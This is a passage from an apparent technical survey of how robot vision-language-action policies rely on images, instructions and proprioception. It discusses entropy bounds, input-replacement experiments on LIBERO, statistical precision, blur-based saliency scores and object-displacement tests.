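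I(L; A | V) = H(L | V) − H(L | A, V)

This quantity is symmetric. It measures how much the action tells us about the instruction when we already have the image, and equally how much the instruction tells us about the action. Since there is a finite set of instructions, H(L | A, V) cannot fall below zero, and Lian and colleagues obtain the bound

I(L; A | V) ≤ H(L | V)

In words, the instruction cannot add more information about the action than the image leaves open about the instruction.

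Take one scene with ten equally likely tasks, as at the start of a LIBERO-Goal run. Each instruction has probability 0.1, so

H(L | V) = −10 × 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits

If every task calls for a recognizably different movement, the action identifies the instruction, so H(L | A, V) is zero and the instruction adds the full 3.32 bits. The instruction can also add less than this bound. With ten paraphrases of a single request, the uncertainty about the wording would still be 3.32 bits, but the wording would add no information about the movement.

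If a scene occurs with only one task, the instruction has probability 1, so H(L | V) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and I(L; A | V) must also be zero. A policy can match these demonstrations equally well with or without the instruction. LIBERO-Long is close to this case. Two of its ten tasks share a scene, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty between them, and the other eight each have their own scene, so the average over the ten tasks is 0.2 bits.

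The entropy bound describes only the combinations of image, instruction and action that occur in the data, whereas an intervention creates new ones. The bound therefore doesn't establish Lian and colleagues' conclusion that zero entropy prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures. Both policies in the block example have I(L; A | V) = 0 on the demonstrations, but one of them would pick up the blue block on request while a bowl stands on the table. Training on such data doesn't reward a policy for following the instruction, but the policy might still inherit a tendency to do so from the pretrained vision-language model.

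They also tried to measure H(L | V) on LIBERO-Goal by testing how well a trained VLA predicts the instruction from the image. The average error was 8.51 nats per token for the ordinary policy (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and 9.47 for a policy trained with their own method. They take the higher value as a sign that their method preserves uncertainty about the task. But there are only ten possible instructions, so the entropy of a whole instruction is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. Average errors of 8 or 9 nats per token mostly show that both networks predict these sentences poorly, so we can learn little from the comparison about how much the images reveal.

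Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that policies learn to predict actions from images alone because they see far less variety in language than in images and actions. A demonstration with T images has T actions but only one instruction. But LIBERO-Goal has the same imbalance, and the ordinary policy follows its instructions almost perfectly, so having one instruction per demonstration does not by itself make a policy ignore language. Whether the image already reveals the task seems to matter more.

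### Using a vision-only policy to improve training

Both groups went on to use a vision-only policy as part of the training of a full one, in nearly opposite ways. Lian and colleagues want the full policy to differ from it. Their starting point is the ratio

log [π(a | v, l) / p(a | v)]

where π is the policy with the instruction l and p is the policy with only the image v. The ratio is large when the instruction makes an action much more likely than the image alone would.

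One method gets both policies from a single network by adding 64 learned tokens to the vision-language model's input. The action generator receives only these tokens' activations from the model. Because the model reads its input in order, tokens placed before the instruction can take in only the image, which gives the vision-only policy. Tokens placed after the instruction take in both, which gives the full policy. The training objective weights the full policy's action error by 0.7 and the vision-only policy's by 0.3, and adds a term meant to increase the ratio.

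Success in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, with the extra tokens alone accounting for 2.3 points of the gain. On a real robot arm with four vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. The reason for these gains is less clear than the formula suggests. In the version that Lian and colleagues train, the added term rewards tokens for making the instruction easier to predict, but those tokens come before the instruction and are computed only from the image, so they cannot contain any information about the request that isn't in the image.

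Xu and colleagues instead begin with a vision-only policy. They first train the action generator on images and actions, with the vision-language model frozen and the instruction masked. Then they add the language tokens and new layers and train everything together. In a simulated pick-and-place test with varied layouts, training the same design in two stages rather than one raised success from 56% to 84% on unseen objects and from 66% to 92% on unseen containers. So a policy that first learns to act from images alone can still learn to use language afterwards.

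Xu and colleagues' comparison with LangForce also shows a drawback of making a policy rely more on the instruction. On a modified LIBERO-Goal where the instruction names a different object, LangForce succeeded in 11% of runs and π0.5 in none. When the objects changed places and the instruction stayed the same, LangForce succeeded in 4% and π0.5 in 38%. They suspect that LangForce's objective makes the policy neglect the visual cues it needs to adapt to a new layout.

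### Removing each input from a one-step policy

The experiments described so far removed vision or language. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also removed proprioception, which they call the state. They used a small VLA that turns random numbers into an action chunk in one step, while similar models refine the chunk over about ten steps. They tested each condition with 500 runs per LIBERO suite.

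| Input removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 85.2% |
| Image | 82.2% | 96.0% | 85.4% | 31.8% |
| Wrist camera | 92.2% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 53.2% |
| Instruction | 82.0% | 97.2% | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| State | 33.8% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 2.0% |

The robot that scored 96.0% on LIBERO-Object without the image could probably still see through its wrist camera. That camera has its own row, which suggests that "image" refers only to the outside camera. If so, the wrist view and the other inputs were enough to fetch one item from a familiar arrangement but not to complete most of the long tasks.

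Without the instruction, the policy's success rate again fell to about 10% on LIBERO-Goal and dropped little on LIBERO-Object. On LIBERO-Long it reached only 55.2%, although the calculated limit is 90% and Lian and colleagues' vision-only policy reached 86.0%. Confusion between the two tasks that share a scene cannot explain a loss of 30 points. A smaller network may need the instruction to keep track of a long task, or the network may have been trained with instructions and reacted badly to an empty one.

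Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether each row is a retrained policy, but the appendix that reports the ablations does not specify this. Its table attributes all the rows to one type of policy, which is consistent with test-time replacement. But the appendix also describes a "no-state policy" that reproduces recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full one, with an error between 0.93 and 1.03 times as large. A network that had learned to use the state would be unlikely to do this if it suddenly received zeros, so retraining seems more likely, at least for this row.

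The figures have also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, the policy trained without the state scored at most 0.4% on every suite, and the policy trained without the image scored 53.4% on LIBERO-Goal instead of 85.4%. The full policy's scores were the same in both versions. Until the design is clear, the table is better evidence about which suites need which inputs than about the size of any single effect.

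Chen and colleagues followed up on the loss of the state with a more controlled experiment. They saved the simulator's exact condition in LIBERO-Object runs, shortly before the grasp and at the grasp, and let either policy continue from there. When they started from just before the grasp in the no-state policy's failed runs, the full policy succeeded in 94.4% of 36 continuations and the no-state policy in 5.6%. When they started from the same point in the full policy's successful runs, the no-state policy succeeded in 38.9%.

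The failed runs were therefore still recoverable, and a policy with access to the state could nearly always recover them. The recorded demonstrations would not have revealed that the state matters, because their images largely show the arm's position and the state seems to add almost nothing. The robot needed the state once its own small errors had moved it to positions the demonstrations never covered.

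## Replacing one input while a trained policy runs

Test-time replacement leaves a robot's network as it is and changes only what the network receives. A complete test has six steps:

1. Freeze the policy's weights and the software that prepares its inputs and carries out its actions.
2. Fix a list of starting states and random seeds, and use it both with and without the intervention.
3. Choose what to put in place of the input.
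4. Choose the queries at which the replacement applies.
5. Run the robot in closed loop, taking every other input fresh from the world.
6. Score the runs and compare them with the unaltered ones.

Each step involves choices that can distort the result.

### Keeping the runs comparable

A policy with frozen weights can still perform differently if the surrounding software changes. One of Chen and colleagues' policies succeeded in 33.0% of LIBERO-Long runs when the robot queried it after every action, and in 85.2% when the robot carried out ten actions between queries. If an experimenter changed this interval along with an input, the interval could account for most of the measured effect. Jiang and colleagues therefore had good reason to keep each model's published preprocessing, action format and interface, although policies with different settings are harder to compare.

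Random numbers need the same care, since many policies generate their actions from them. *MiniWAM* (2026), which introduces a compact world-action model, describes a seeding scheme for ordinary LIBERO tests. Trial i begins from the i-th saved starting state and uses the seed 42 + i for the simulator and the software. The policy receives that seed again at every query. Applying the same rule with and without an intervention gives every altered run a matching unaltered run. Resetting the seed at each query also keeps the pair matched when one condition uses extra random numbers, for example to generate noisy images. But the policy then starts from the same random numbers at every query of a run, so repeating the test with other seeds is worthwhile.

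Keeping only the starting states from which the unaltered policy succeeded can also be misleading. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time from every starting state. After this selection its baseline is 100%, but a rerun with new seeds and no intervention would give 80%, and the difference would look like a 20-point effect. Kim and Park begin from a successful run because they need one to divide the task into phases. They avoid this error by estimating each contribution from new runs that share a seed.

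### Choosing the replacement

A network needs a value for every input, so the experimenter has to replace an input rather than leave it out. For vision, *DeRail* fills both camera views with a single greyish-brown colour, the average of a reference LIBERO image. This removes all information about the scene, but it also gives the policy an image unlike anything in its training, with no objects, edges or robot arm.

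*DeRail* freezes proprioception by recording the gripper's position, orientation and finger joints at the first query and repeating those eight numbers for the rest of the run. The reading is correct at first and becomes false as the arm moves. Once the gripper is beside a bowl, the cameras show it there while the reading still gives its starting position. A policy that depends heavily on the reading might keep repeating its opening movement and so fail because of false information rather than missing information.

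Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, showed that a proprioceptive reading can mislead a real robot. The robot used π0, the predecessor of π0.5, to pick up a cup and place it elsewhere. They closed the gripper too early, so that its reading suggested a successful grasp although the cup was not in it. In 46 of 50 trials the robot carried on to the destination without the cup. When they set the proprioceptive input to zero, it did so in only 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33. In normal trials, however, zeroing the input reduced success from 70% to 40%.

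Zero is not always a neutral value either. Zhao and colleagues switch off proprioception according to how it enters the network. If the network converts the reading into a vector, they set the vector to zero. If the reading appears as text in the prompt, they either write zeros or mask that text. Written zeros still describe a definite robot state, whereas a mask leaves the state unspecified. They apply these changes to single predictions in 180 recorded situations, keeping the image, instruction and random numbers fixed, and regard the results as a complement to closed-loop tests.

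To test reliance on language, *DeRail* replaces every instruction with "remain still" but still scores the robot on the original task. A policy that followed language perfectly would stay still and score zero, while one that ignored language would score as well as before. A score between these extremes is harder to interpret because the robot may have partly obeyed, carried out a different task or reacted badly to an unusual sentence. An empty instruction would rule out obedience as the cause of failure, but the input might still be unfamiliar to the policy.

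### Timing and scoring

A replacement can take effect only when the policy is next queried, because the robot already has the actions for the current chunk. *DeRail* applies its replacements at every query from the start of the run. This measures the total effect but gives little information about when the policy needed the input. For example, if the robot never reaches the bowl without images, we cannot tell from that run whether it would also have needed images to lift the bowl.

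Experimenters usually score a run by whether the simulator registers the original goal as complete within a step limit, so a run can count as a complete failure when the intervention only slows the arm. *MiniWAM* allows 700 steps on LIBERO-Long and 400 on the other suites. Altered and unaltered runs need the same limit, and the experimenter should also watch what the robot does, since a failed run may contain a well-executed attempt at the wrong task.

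### Five policies on LIBERO

*DeRail* applies this protocol to OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 and two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. For every policy and intervention, the robot attempts each of the 40 LIBERO tasks from 50 starting states, for a total of 2,000 runs. The table gives average success over the four suites. π0.5 and LingBot-VA have no figure for proprioception because their standard versions don't take it as a separate input.

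| Policy | Reported score with all inputs | "Remain still" | Frozen proprioception | Constant image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 60.3% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 19.3% | 7.9% | 1.7% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 55.6% | – | 1.9% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 46.0% | 86.6% | 0.0% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 58.7% | – | 0.1% |

With a constant image, no policy had an average success rate above 1.9%. Nearly all the remaining successes came from π0 and π0.5 on LIBERO-Goal, where they scored 6.8% and 7.4%. In these runs the arm kept moving towards the stove while rotating in a nearly constant direction, and sometimes happened to turn the knob. If all the successes came from "turn on the stove", which has 50 runs per condition, π0 completed that task in 34 runs and π0.5 in 37, without any useful image. Testing only that task would have made both policies appear to manage fairly well without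 vision.

The averages for language and proprioception conceal large differences between suites.

| Intervention and policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Remain still": OpenVLA-OFT | 58.4% | 96.2% | 9.2% | 77.4% |
| "Remain still": π0 | 26.2% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 19.0% |
| "Remain still": π0.5 | 67.4% | 66.6% | 12.8% | 75.6% |
| "Remain still": Fast-WAM | 40.0% | 86.6% | 4.2% | 53.2% |
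| "Remain still": LingBot-VA | 82.6% | 58.0% | 9.8% | 84.2% |
| Frozen proprioception: OpenVLA-OFT | 7.2% | 34.6% | 31.4% | 93.4% |
| Frozen proprioception: π0 | 6.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Frozen proprioception: Fast-WAM | 82.8% | 89.8% | 95.6% | 78.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.2% of LIBERO-Object runs but only 9.2% of LIBERO-Goal runs when its instruction was replaced with one to remain still. The policy evidently needs the original instruction to choose among the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, while in LIBERO-Object the scene is enough to identify the task.

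On LIBERO-Object, the policies with lower scores often still went through a recognizable task, though not the one being scored. In one example LingBot-VA grasped the wrong object, and in another π0 grasped the right one but failed to complete the lift. Both count as failures, so the table understates how much purposeful behaviour remained after the instruction changed. With constant images, by contrast, the arms mostly drifted in one direction, moved erratically or barely moved.

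An earlier experiment in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. The policy's success on LIBERO-Object was again almost unchanged, which suggests that the result does not depend on the words "remain still". *LIBERO-Plus* reports a significant loss only on LIBERO-Long. The lack of a significant loss on LIBERO-Goal is hard to explain, because a policy without the instruction should complete the right task there about one time in ten. Some other cue may have identified the task, or the blank may not have removed the instruction completely.

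The effect of freezing proprioception varies widely, which *DeRail* attributes to differences between policies. The effect also depends on the task suite, since OpenVLA-OFT alone ranged from 7.2% on LIBERO-Spatial to 93.4% on LIBERO-Long. The high score on LIBERO-Long is surprising because long tasks give a frozen reading more time to become wrong. Repeating the test with an average state or a masked reading would show whether LIBERO-Long still differs so much.

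### How precise the figures are

The standard error of a success rate p measured over n independent runs is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For n = 500, the number of runs in each suite and condition, the error is largest at p = 0.5:

SE = √(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.022

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives the figures near 50% a margin of about 4.4 percentage points. The margin is about 2.5 points for OpenVLA-OFT's 9.2% on LIBERO-Goal and about 1.7 points for its 96.2% on LIBERO-Object. For a policy with no successes in 500 runs, this formula would give a margin of zero, which is too small. The Wilson interval is a better approximation near 0% and 100%, and its upper limit in this case is a true success rate of 0.8%.

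The same calculation helps interpret π0.5's 12.8% on LIBERO-Goal, which is above the 10% expected of a policy that cannot tell the tasks apart. That is 64 successes instead of 50, a difference of about two standard errors, and one such deviation among five policies could easily be chance. The 10% limit also assumes that the robot completes only one goal per run. A robot that finishes one task and then drifts into another has a second opportunity to meet the goal being scored.

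These intervals apply to further runs on the same tasks and are less informative about new tasks. Suppose all 46 successes behind OpenVLA-OFT's 9.2% success rate came from one of the ten tasks. The standard error would be about 0.4 percentage points if we treat the ten tasks as fixed, but 9.2 points, as large as the estimate itself, if we treat them as a sample from a larger collection. Testing more tasks would reduce the larger standard error much more than testing more starting states.

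The baseline scores, measured with all inputs, are another source of error because *DeRail* took them from the papers or released models and did not rerun them alongside the interventions. Chen and colleagues independently tested the official π0 and π0.5 models with 500 runs per suite and got averages of 93.7% and 97.7%, within one point of the 94.2% and 96.9% that *DeRail* used. The baseline for LingBot-VA is less reliable, because *DeRail* used community-released models for three suites and the official one only for LIBERO-Long.

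Borrowed baselines matter little for a large drop, such as OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.9% to 9.2% on LIBERO-Goal, but they matter a great deal for a small one, such as its drop from 98.4% to 96.2% on LIBERO-Object. Even if both LIBERO-Object figures came from 500 runs, their difference would have a standard error of about one point, so sampling error and small differences in software could together explain the drop. The LIBERO-Object result is good evidence that the new instruction had little effect, but it can't establish that the instruction had any effect at all.

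### Why a policy trained without images can do better

The small policy that Chen and colleagues tested without images scored 96.0% on LIBERO-Object, while all five policies in *DeRail* scored 0.0% there when given constant images. These results are compatible if Chen and colleagues also trained their policy without images, as seems likely, because it could then learn to rely on the other inputs.

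A simple example shows how retraining and replacement can give different answers. Suppose an arm has to move z centimetres to reach a jar. The image reveals this distance as v = z, and another input reveals it as s = z. A network with the output

a = w·v + (1 − w)·s

makes no error in training for any w between 0 and 1, because v and s are always equal. If an experimenter now replaces v with a constant c, the output becomes w·c + (1 − w)·z, and the arm misses by

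error = w·|z − c|

With z = 10, c = 4 and w = 0.8, the arm moves 5.2 cm instead of 10 cm and misses the jar by 4.8 cm. A network retrained without v would learn a = s and make no error. Retraining therefore gives the same result for every w, although w determines how heavily the original network relies on the image. The error in the replacement test does depend on w, but it also depends on c. With c = 9, the same network would miss by only 0.8 cm.

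In LIBERO the objects stay in nearly the same places, so other inputs can often substitute for the image. *RageVLA* (2026), which trains a policy on rearranged demonstrations, argues that models trained on the original demonstrations learn to replay trajectories. A network trained without images could follow such a trajectory using the arm's own position. A network trained with images doesn't need to learn this and may instead use the camera to track the arm's progress, so it may not have learned how to continue when the image is removed.

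However, the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues' policy seems to have kept its wrist camera, whereas *DeRail* blanked both views. Their network also differs from the five in *DeRail*.

Comparing the two kinds of test can show that a policy has become sensitive to an input its tasks don't require. Lian and colleagues' policy, trained without instructions, succeeded in 99.6% of LIBERO-Object runs, so the images are enough for that suite. Yet π0's success rate there fell to 30.2% when its instruction changed to "remain still". The two kinds of test agree much more closely on LIBERO-Goal, because the starting image doesn't identify the task. The retrained policy succeeded in 9.8% of runs there, and the policies in *DeRail* succeeded in between 1.6% and 12.8%.

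π0's 7.9% with a frozen proprioceptive reading shows what happened when one trained network received outdated readings, so it does not establish that every robot policy needs proprioception. *VLANeXt Family* (2026), a study of VLA design choices, finds that giving proprioception to the vision-language model works best on LIBERO, but that leaving it out works better than feeding it only to the part that generates actions.

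### Whether the collapse reflects unfamiliar input

A policy may fail with a constant image only because it never received one in training. The image passes through many layers trained on ordinary scenes, and the resulting activations may be unusual enough to disrupt the whole computation, including the processing of the instruction and proprioception. A policy that made little use of the objects' positions could therefore still score zero. The constant-image result shows that all five policies need something like a normal image, but not that they use its content to find objects.

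This objection applies only when the success rate collapses. If a policy still succeeds, the strangeness of the input makes the result more convincing. OpenVLA-OFT's 96.2% on LIBERO-Object and Fast-WAM's 95.6% on LIBERO-Goal with frozen proprioception are therefore easier to interpret than the 0% results.

One way to address the objection is to try several replacements that are unfamiliar in different ways. Besides an average image, Kim and Park use a uniform grey image, a heavily blurred version of the current view, and random noise with the current view's average brightness. The blurred image preserves the rough layout, which the grey one removes. Kim and Park test whether the replacements give similar results in individual phases of a task. If they do, the result is less likely to depend on one image's peculiarities. The replacements could still all fail for the same reason, since none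 of them resembles a normal camera image.

A stronger test replaces an input with one that is familiar on its own. In a smaller experiment, *DeRail* started OpenVLA-OFT partway towards a bowl from 20 configurations, with the instruction "remain still". The robot lifted the bowl every time when it received current camera images. When both cameras were frozen at the initial images from the normal starting pose, it never lifted the bowl or tried to close the gripper. The frozen images were ordinary LIBERO images, so their appearance alone cannot explain the failure. But it is still unusual to pair an image from the start of a run with an arm reading from the middle.

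Familiar replacements are easier to find for language. In Xie and Alanwar's instruction swaps, the sentence and the scene both appear in the policy's training data, though not necessarily together. Each LIBERO-Goal scene allows nine swaps, which gives 450 runs per condition with five starting states for each task. LIBERO-Spatial allows none, because its ten tasks share one goal. Xie and Alanwar also repeat the swaps with paraphrases, deleted words, random letters and an empty string. Comparing these versions separates the effect of a different request from the effect of increasingly strange wording.

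A similar swap is difficult for images, because a picture from another run may show the arm in the wrong place. *RageVLA* avoids this problem by giving its policy object positions as a separate input, so an experimenter can enter a false but plausible position without making the rest of the input unusual. Such changes altered the policy's behaviour even in LIBERO's original layouts, which is direct evidence that the policy uses the positions. This result doesn't show whether a policy that has to find objects from pixels also uses their positions.

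Researchers can also make the replacement familiar through training. *DeRail* added demonstrations of "remain still" to OpenVLA-OFT's training, but the arm still kept moving when it received that instruction during a task, so unfamiliar wording cannot fully explain the failure. To test vision in the same way, researchers could include constant images in some training examples. But the network might then learn to act without images, as may have happened in Shikada and colleagues' dropout experiment, and the test would no longer measure how much the original policy relied on them.

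## Changing parts of what the robot sees

A constant image hides the requested object, the other objects, the table and the robot's arm all at once, so a failure doesn't reveal which of them the policy was using. Suppose a policy has memorized where the red block always stands and uses the camera only to track how far its gripper is from that spot. Without images, it would fail just as completely as a policy that uses the camera to find the block. An experimenter can distinguish the two by leaving most of the image intact and hiding the block, removing it or moving it to the other side of the table.

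### Hiding objects from navigation agents

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, hid objects from six trained indoor agents. The photographs at each viewpoint in Room-to-Room show about 35 labelled objects, and the instruction mentions about five of them. The researchers filled the boxes around the mentioned objects with the average colour of their surroundings. As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen objects. The table gives the change in success relative to each agent's normal rate.

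| Intervention | Room-to-Room, four agents | Room-Across-Room (English), two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hide every object except walls, floors and ceilings | −34% to −67% | −30% to −43% |
| Hide the objects that the instruction mentions | −5% to −24% | −19% to −23% |
| Hide as many random objects | −3% to −19% | −16% to −20% |
| Mask the object words in the instruction | −20% to −38% | −32% to −48% |
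| Flip some views left to right | −30% to −59% | −36% to −47% |

When every object mentioned in the instructions was hidden, all four agents still succeeded in more than 44% of Room-to-Room runs, compared with 50% to 64% normally. For each of the six agents, hiding the mentioned objects lowered the success rate by only two to five points more than hiding random ones. An agent told to stop by the table could evidently often stop in the right place without seeing it.

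Zhu and colleagues conclude that the agents do not reliably match words to objects. The agents may also have been able to find the route without landmarks, since Hu and colleagues had already shown that the map can offer so few directions that landmarks are unnecessary. The large effect of flipping the views supports this explanation, because flipping leaves every object visible but puts a door on the left when the instruction says it is on the right.

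### Scoring each region by blurring it

Hiding objects requires someone to decide in advance which ones might matter. *Embodied Interpretability* instead blurs random parts of the image and calculates how strongly each part affects the action. For one moment of a run, the procedure is:

1. Query the policy with the normal images V and record its action, π(V).
2. Lay a 7 × 7 grid over the images and draw a random mask m, which equals 1 in the cells to keep and 0 in the cells to blur. Each cell has probability p of staying sharp.
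3. Combine the sharp and blurred images into Ṽ = m·V + (1 − m)·V_blur.
4. Query the policy with Ṽ and compute the squared change in its action, δ = ‖π(Ṽ) − π(V)‖².
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with N masks and add up δ, for each location i, over the masks that blurred it.

Dividing by the expected number of such masks gives the Interventional Significance Score (ISS):

ISS(i) = Σₖ (1 − mₖ(i)) · δₖ / (N(1 − p))

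The experiments use N = 100 and p = 0.3, so each location is blurry in about 70 of the 100 images. (The algorithm defines p as the probability of keeping a cell, although the paper elsewhere calls it a masking probability.)

Suppose an image has only two regions, a block and a wall, and blurring the block always changes the action by δ = 1, while blurring the wall has no effect. The block's score is 1. The wall's score is 0.7, because 70% of the images with a blurry wall also have a blurry block. The ranking is correct, but a high score alone doesn't show that a region matters. With 100 masks, the wall's score has a standard error of about 0.07 from the random choice of masks, so regions with similar scores can swap ranks by chance.

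The paper proves that the estimate is unbiased, which means that it is correct on average over many draws of the masks:

E[ISS(i)] = P(m(i) = 0) · E[δ | m(i) = 0] / (1 − p) = E[δ | m(i) = 0]

The last step works because the probability of blurring location i is exactly 1 − p. The proof also assumes that the masks are independent draws and that the policy always returns the same action for the same masked image. π0.5, the policy in the experiments, needs a fixed random seed to meet the second assumption. Otherwise, δ would usually be above zero even without any blur.

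The proof shows that the estimate is unbiased for the average change in action when location i is blurred along with a random 70% or so of the other locations. The paper formally defines ISS using a different intervention, which replaces a single token with an average one and leaves the rest of the input unchanged. The proof does not show that the two interventions give the same result. Changing the blur or p would also change the quantity being estimated.

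Another assumption concerns the use of squared differences. The formal definition measures how far the policy's whole distribution of possible actions shifts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If both distributions are Gaussian with the same fixed variance σ² in every direction and means μ₁ and μ₂, this divergence is

D = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²)

and the squared difference is a fair substitute. It stops being one when a policy has several good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The average of those two actions leads straight into the obstacle, and a blur that removes one option could have very different effects on the average and on the distribution. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

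### From influential regions to a prediction of success

To turn the scores into one number, *Embodied Interpretability* divides each image into the robot itself, the task's objects and supports, and everything else, which it calls nuisance. Nuisance includes walls, reflections and distractor objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is the share of the highest-scoring locations that fall in the nuisance region, averaged over images:

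NMR@k = E[ |Hₖ ∩ nuisance| / |Hₖ| ]

Here Hₖ is the set of top-scoring locations. The formal definition selects the locations that make up the top k% of the total score, while the appendix describes selecting the highest-scoring pixels by rank. Scores like the wall's 0.7 add to the total without reflecting any real influence, so they affect the first selection but not the second.

The experimenters fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with five random seeds and 25 trials per task and seed. The average success rate was 59.1% on the training tasks and 24.0% on the new ones. Across all combinations of task and seed, NMR@10 correlated with success at −0.77, so the model tended to succeed less often when the background had more influence.

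This correlation is substantial, but several features of the analysis weaken it as evidence about generalization. The analysis pools familiar and new tasks, so a general difference between the two groups could produce much of the correlation. The experimenters also tried five cutoffs, and −0.77 is the strongest correlation they found, although they report only slightly weaker ones at the extremes. The 205 data points come from 41 tasks, and 13 of the 18 familiar tasks had the same success rate with every seed, so the seeds add little independent information.

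The difficulty of a task could also affect both numbers. The policy never succeeded at three of its familiar tasks, including placing cups on a holder, but succeeded in 98.4% of trials at a new one, taking a USB stick out of a computer. NMR also isn't adjusted for the size of the background. If nuisance covers 60% of an image, a heat map unrelated to the image's content would have an expected NMR of 0.6. A direct test would change how much a policy depends on the background, for instance by training it with varied walls, and check whether its success on new tasks also changes.

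The division into relevant and irrelevant regions is also debatable. The paper treats shadows as irrelevant, but a gripper's shadow can help a robot judge how high the gripper is above the table. ISS also takes 5.2 seconds to analyse each moment, compared with 0.08 seconds for an ordinary query, so it is suited to studying recordings rather than monitoring a working robot.

Even a perfectly accurate score for every region wouldn't show how the policy uses what it sees there. If blurring a bowl changes the action, the policy may have used the bowl's position, or it may have used the bowl to recognize a familiar scene and recall what to do there. The experimenter has to move the bowl to distinguish these uses.

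### Removing or moving the requested object

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered a LIBERO task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the arm still reached to where the bottle usually stands and tried to grasp it. With the bottle back and the instruction replaced by "xxx" or random letters, the arm fetched the bottle along almost the same path as before.

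These are individual examples without counts, so they show that such behaviour occurs but not how often. The grasp at the empty spot still shows that the policy could start the movement without detecting the bottle. However, the training demonstrations never taught the policy what to do when an object is missing. Moving the object is a fairer test because the policy can still complete the task.

Success fell quickly as Zhou and colleagues moved the object further from its usual position. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded beyond 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4. When object positions were changed throughout LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two in none. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to memorized action sequences. But a policy that located the object but could not steer the arm to an unfamiliar place would also score zero,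 so the success rate alone is not enough to confirm memorization.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* addresses the problem by recording where the gripper first closes. It tests six policies on five LIBERO-Object tasks, using the object swap and the request for a different object in an unchanged scene, both described earlier. The table shows how often the gripper first closed at each location. TurboVLA and SmolVLA are smaller VLAs, and π0-FAST is a variant of π0.

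| Policy | Runs per test | Object moved: old place | Object moved: the object itself | New request: scene's original target | New request: requested object's training place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 |
| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 |

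After the move, five of the policies went to the old place in 796 of 800 runs. The new requests show that they did so for different reasons. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA, and usually SmolVLA, kept going to the target of the scene's original task, which fits Xie and Alanwar's finding that OpenVLA-OFT ignores the instruction where the layout predicts the task. The three π policies responded to the new request, but mostly by going to where the requested object had stood in training, though it was now in full view elsewhere. Of the six policies, only π0.5 closed its gripper on the newly requested object first, and it did so in two runs.

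For the π policies, the instruction acted like a label for a stored location. Changing the words redirected the arm, so the policies' actions clearly depended on language, and a simple instruction test would have given a misleadingly good result.

### Information the policy has but seldom follows

π0.5 is the interesting case because its failure does not come from an inability to find the object. When the experimenters moved an object, the attention from its name in the instruction moved to its new position in the image. After LIBERO training, this attention was 6.4 times the average over the image in π0.5, but close to the average in π0 and π0-FAST. The arm nevertheless usually went to the old place, which is where the paper gets its title.

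*Seeing Is Not Reaching* tests whether the object's new position influenced the arm by blocking, one at a time, the two routes through which the instruction can affect the action. In the first route, the model combines the words with the parts of the image and passes the result to the action generator. In the second, the action generator receives the words directly. The image and the instruction stay the same throughout.

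This experiment used a stricter count, which left out two tasks in which the moved object happened to stand where other tasks had taught the robot to reach. By this count, the unmodified π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, so the object's visible position guided those 29 runs. Blocking the direct route instead raised the number to 64. In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 runs with the direct route blocked, because the visible and remembered positions are the same in those scenes.

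The same measurements can correct the behaviour. Let v be the direction in which π0.5 adjusts its action at each refinement step, v_g the change in v due to the route through the image, and v_d the change due to the direct route. The correction replaces v with

v′ = v + 5v_g − v_d

which strengthens the influence of the visible object and cancels that of the direct route. On all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with moved objects, this raised the share of runs in which the gripper first closed on the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and success from 16.6% to 40.8%. No further training was necessary, so π0.5 already had some of the skill to fetch objects from unfamiliar places. For milk, the policy went from 0 to 46 correct first grasps in 50 runs. For barbecue sauce, whose name drew little attention to the right object, the correction did not help.

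The experimenters chose the factor of 5 using some of the starting states they later tested on, and they ran each condition with one random seed. These choices may inflate the gain somewhat but could hardly explain a change as large as the one for milk.

### When the image contradicts the instruction

In the π policies, a location linked to the instruction outweighed the object in the image. *LA4VLA* found the opposite imbalance when it varied only the image given to a small policy trained on short directional movements. The experimenters ran 100 cases in each condition. They compared the predicted displacement d with the demonstrated displacement d* by the cosine of the angle between them:

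cos = (d · d*) / (‖d‖ ‖d*‖)

A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction.

| Image | Movement on the instructed side | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| The one paired with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Same scene, not paired with the instruction | 66% | 0.37 |
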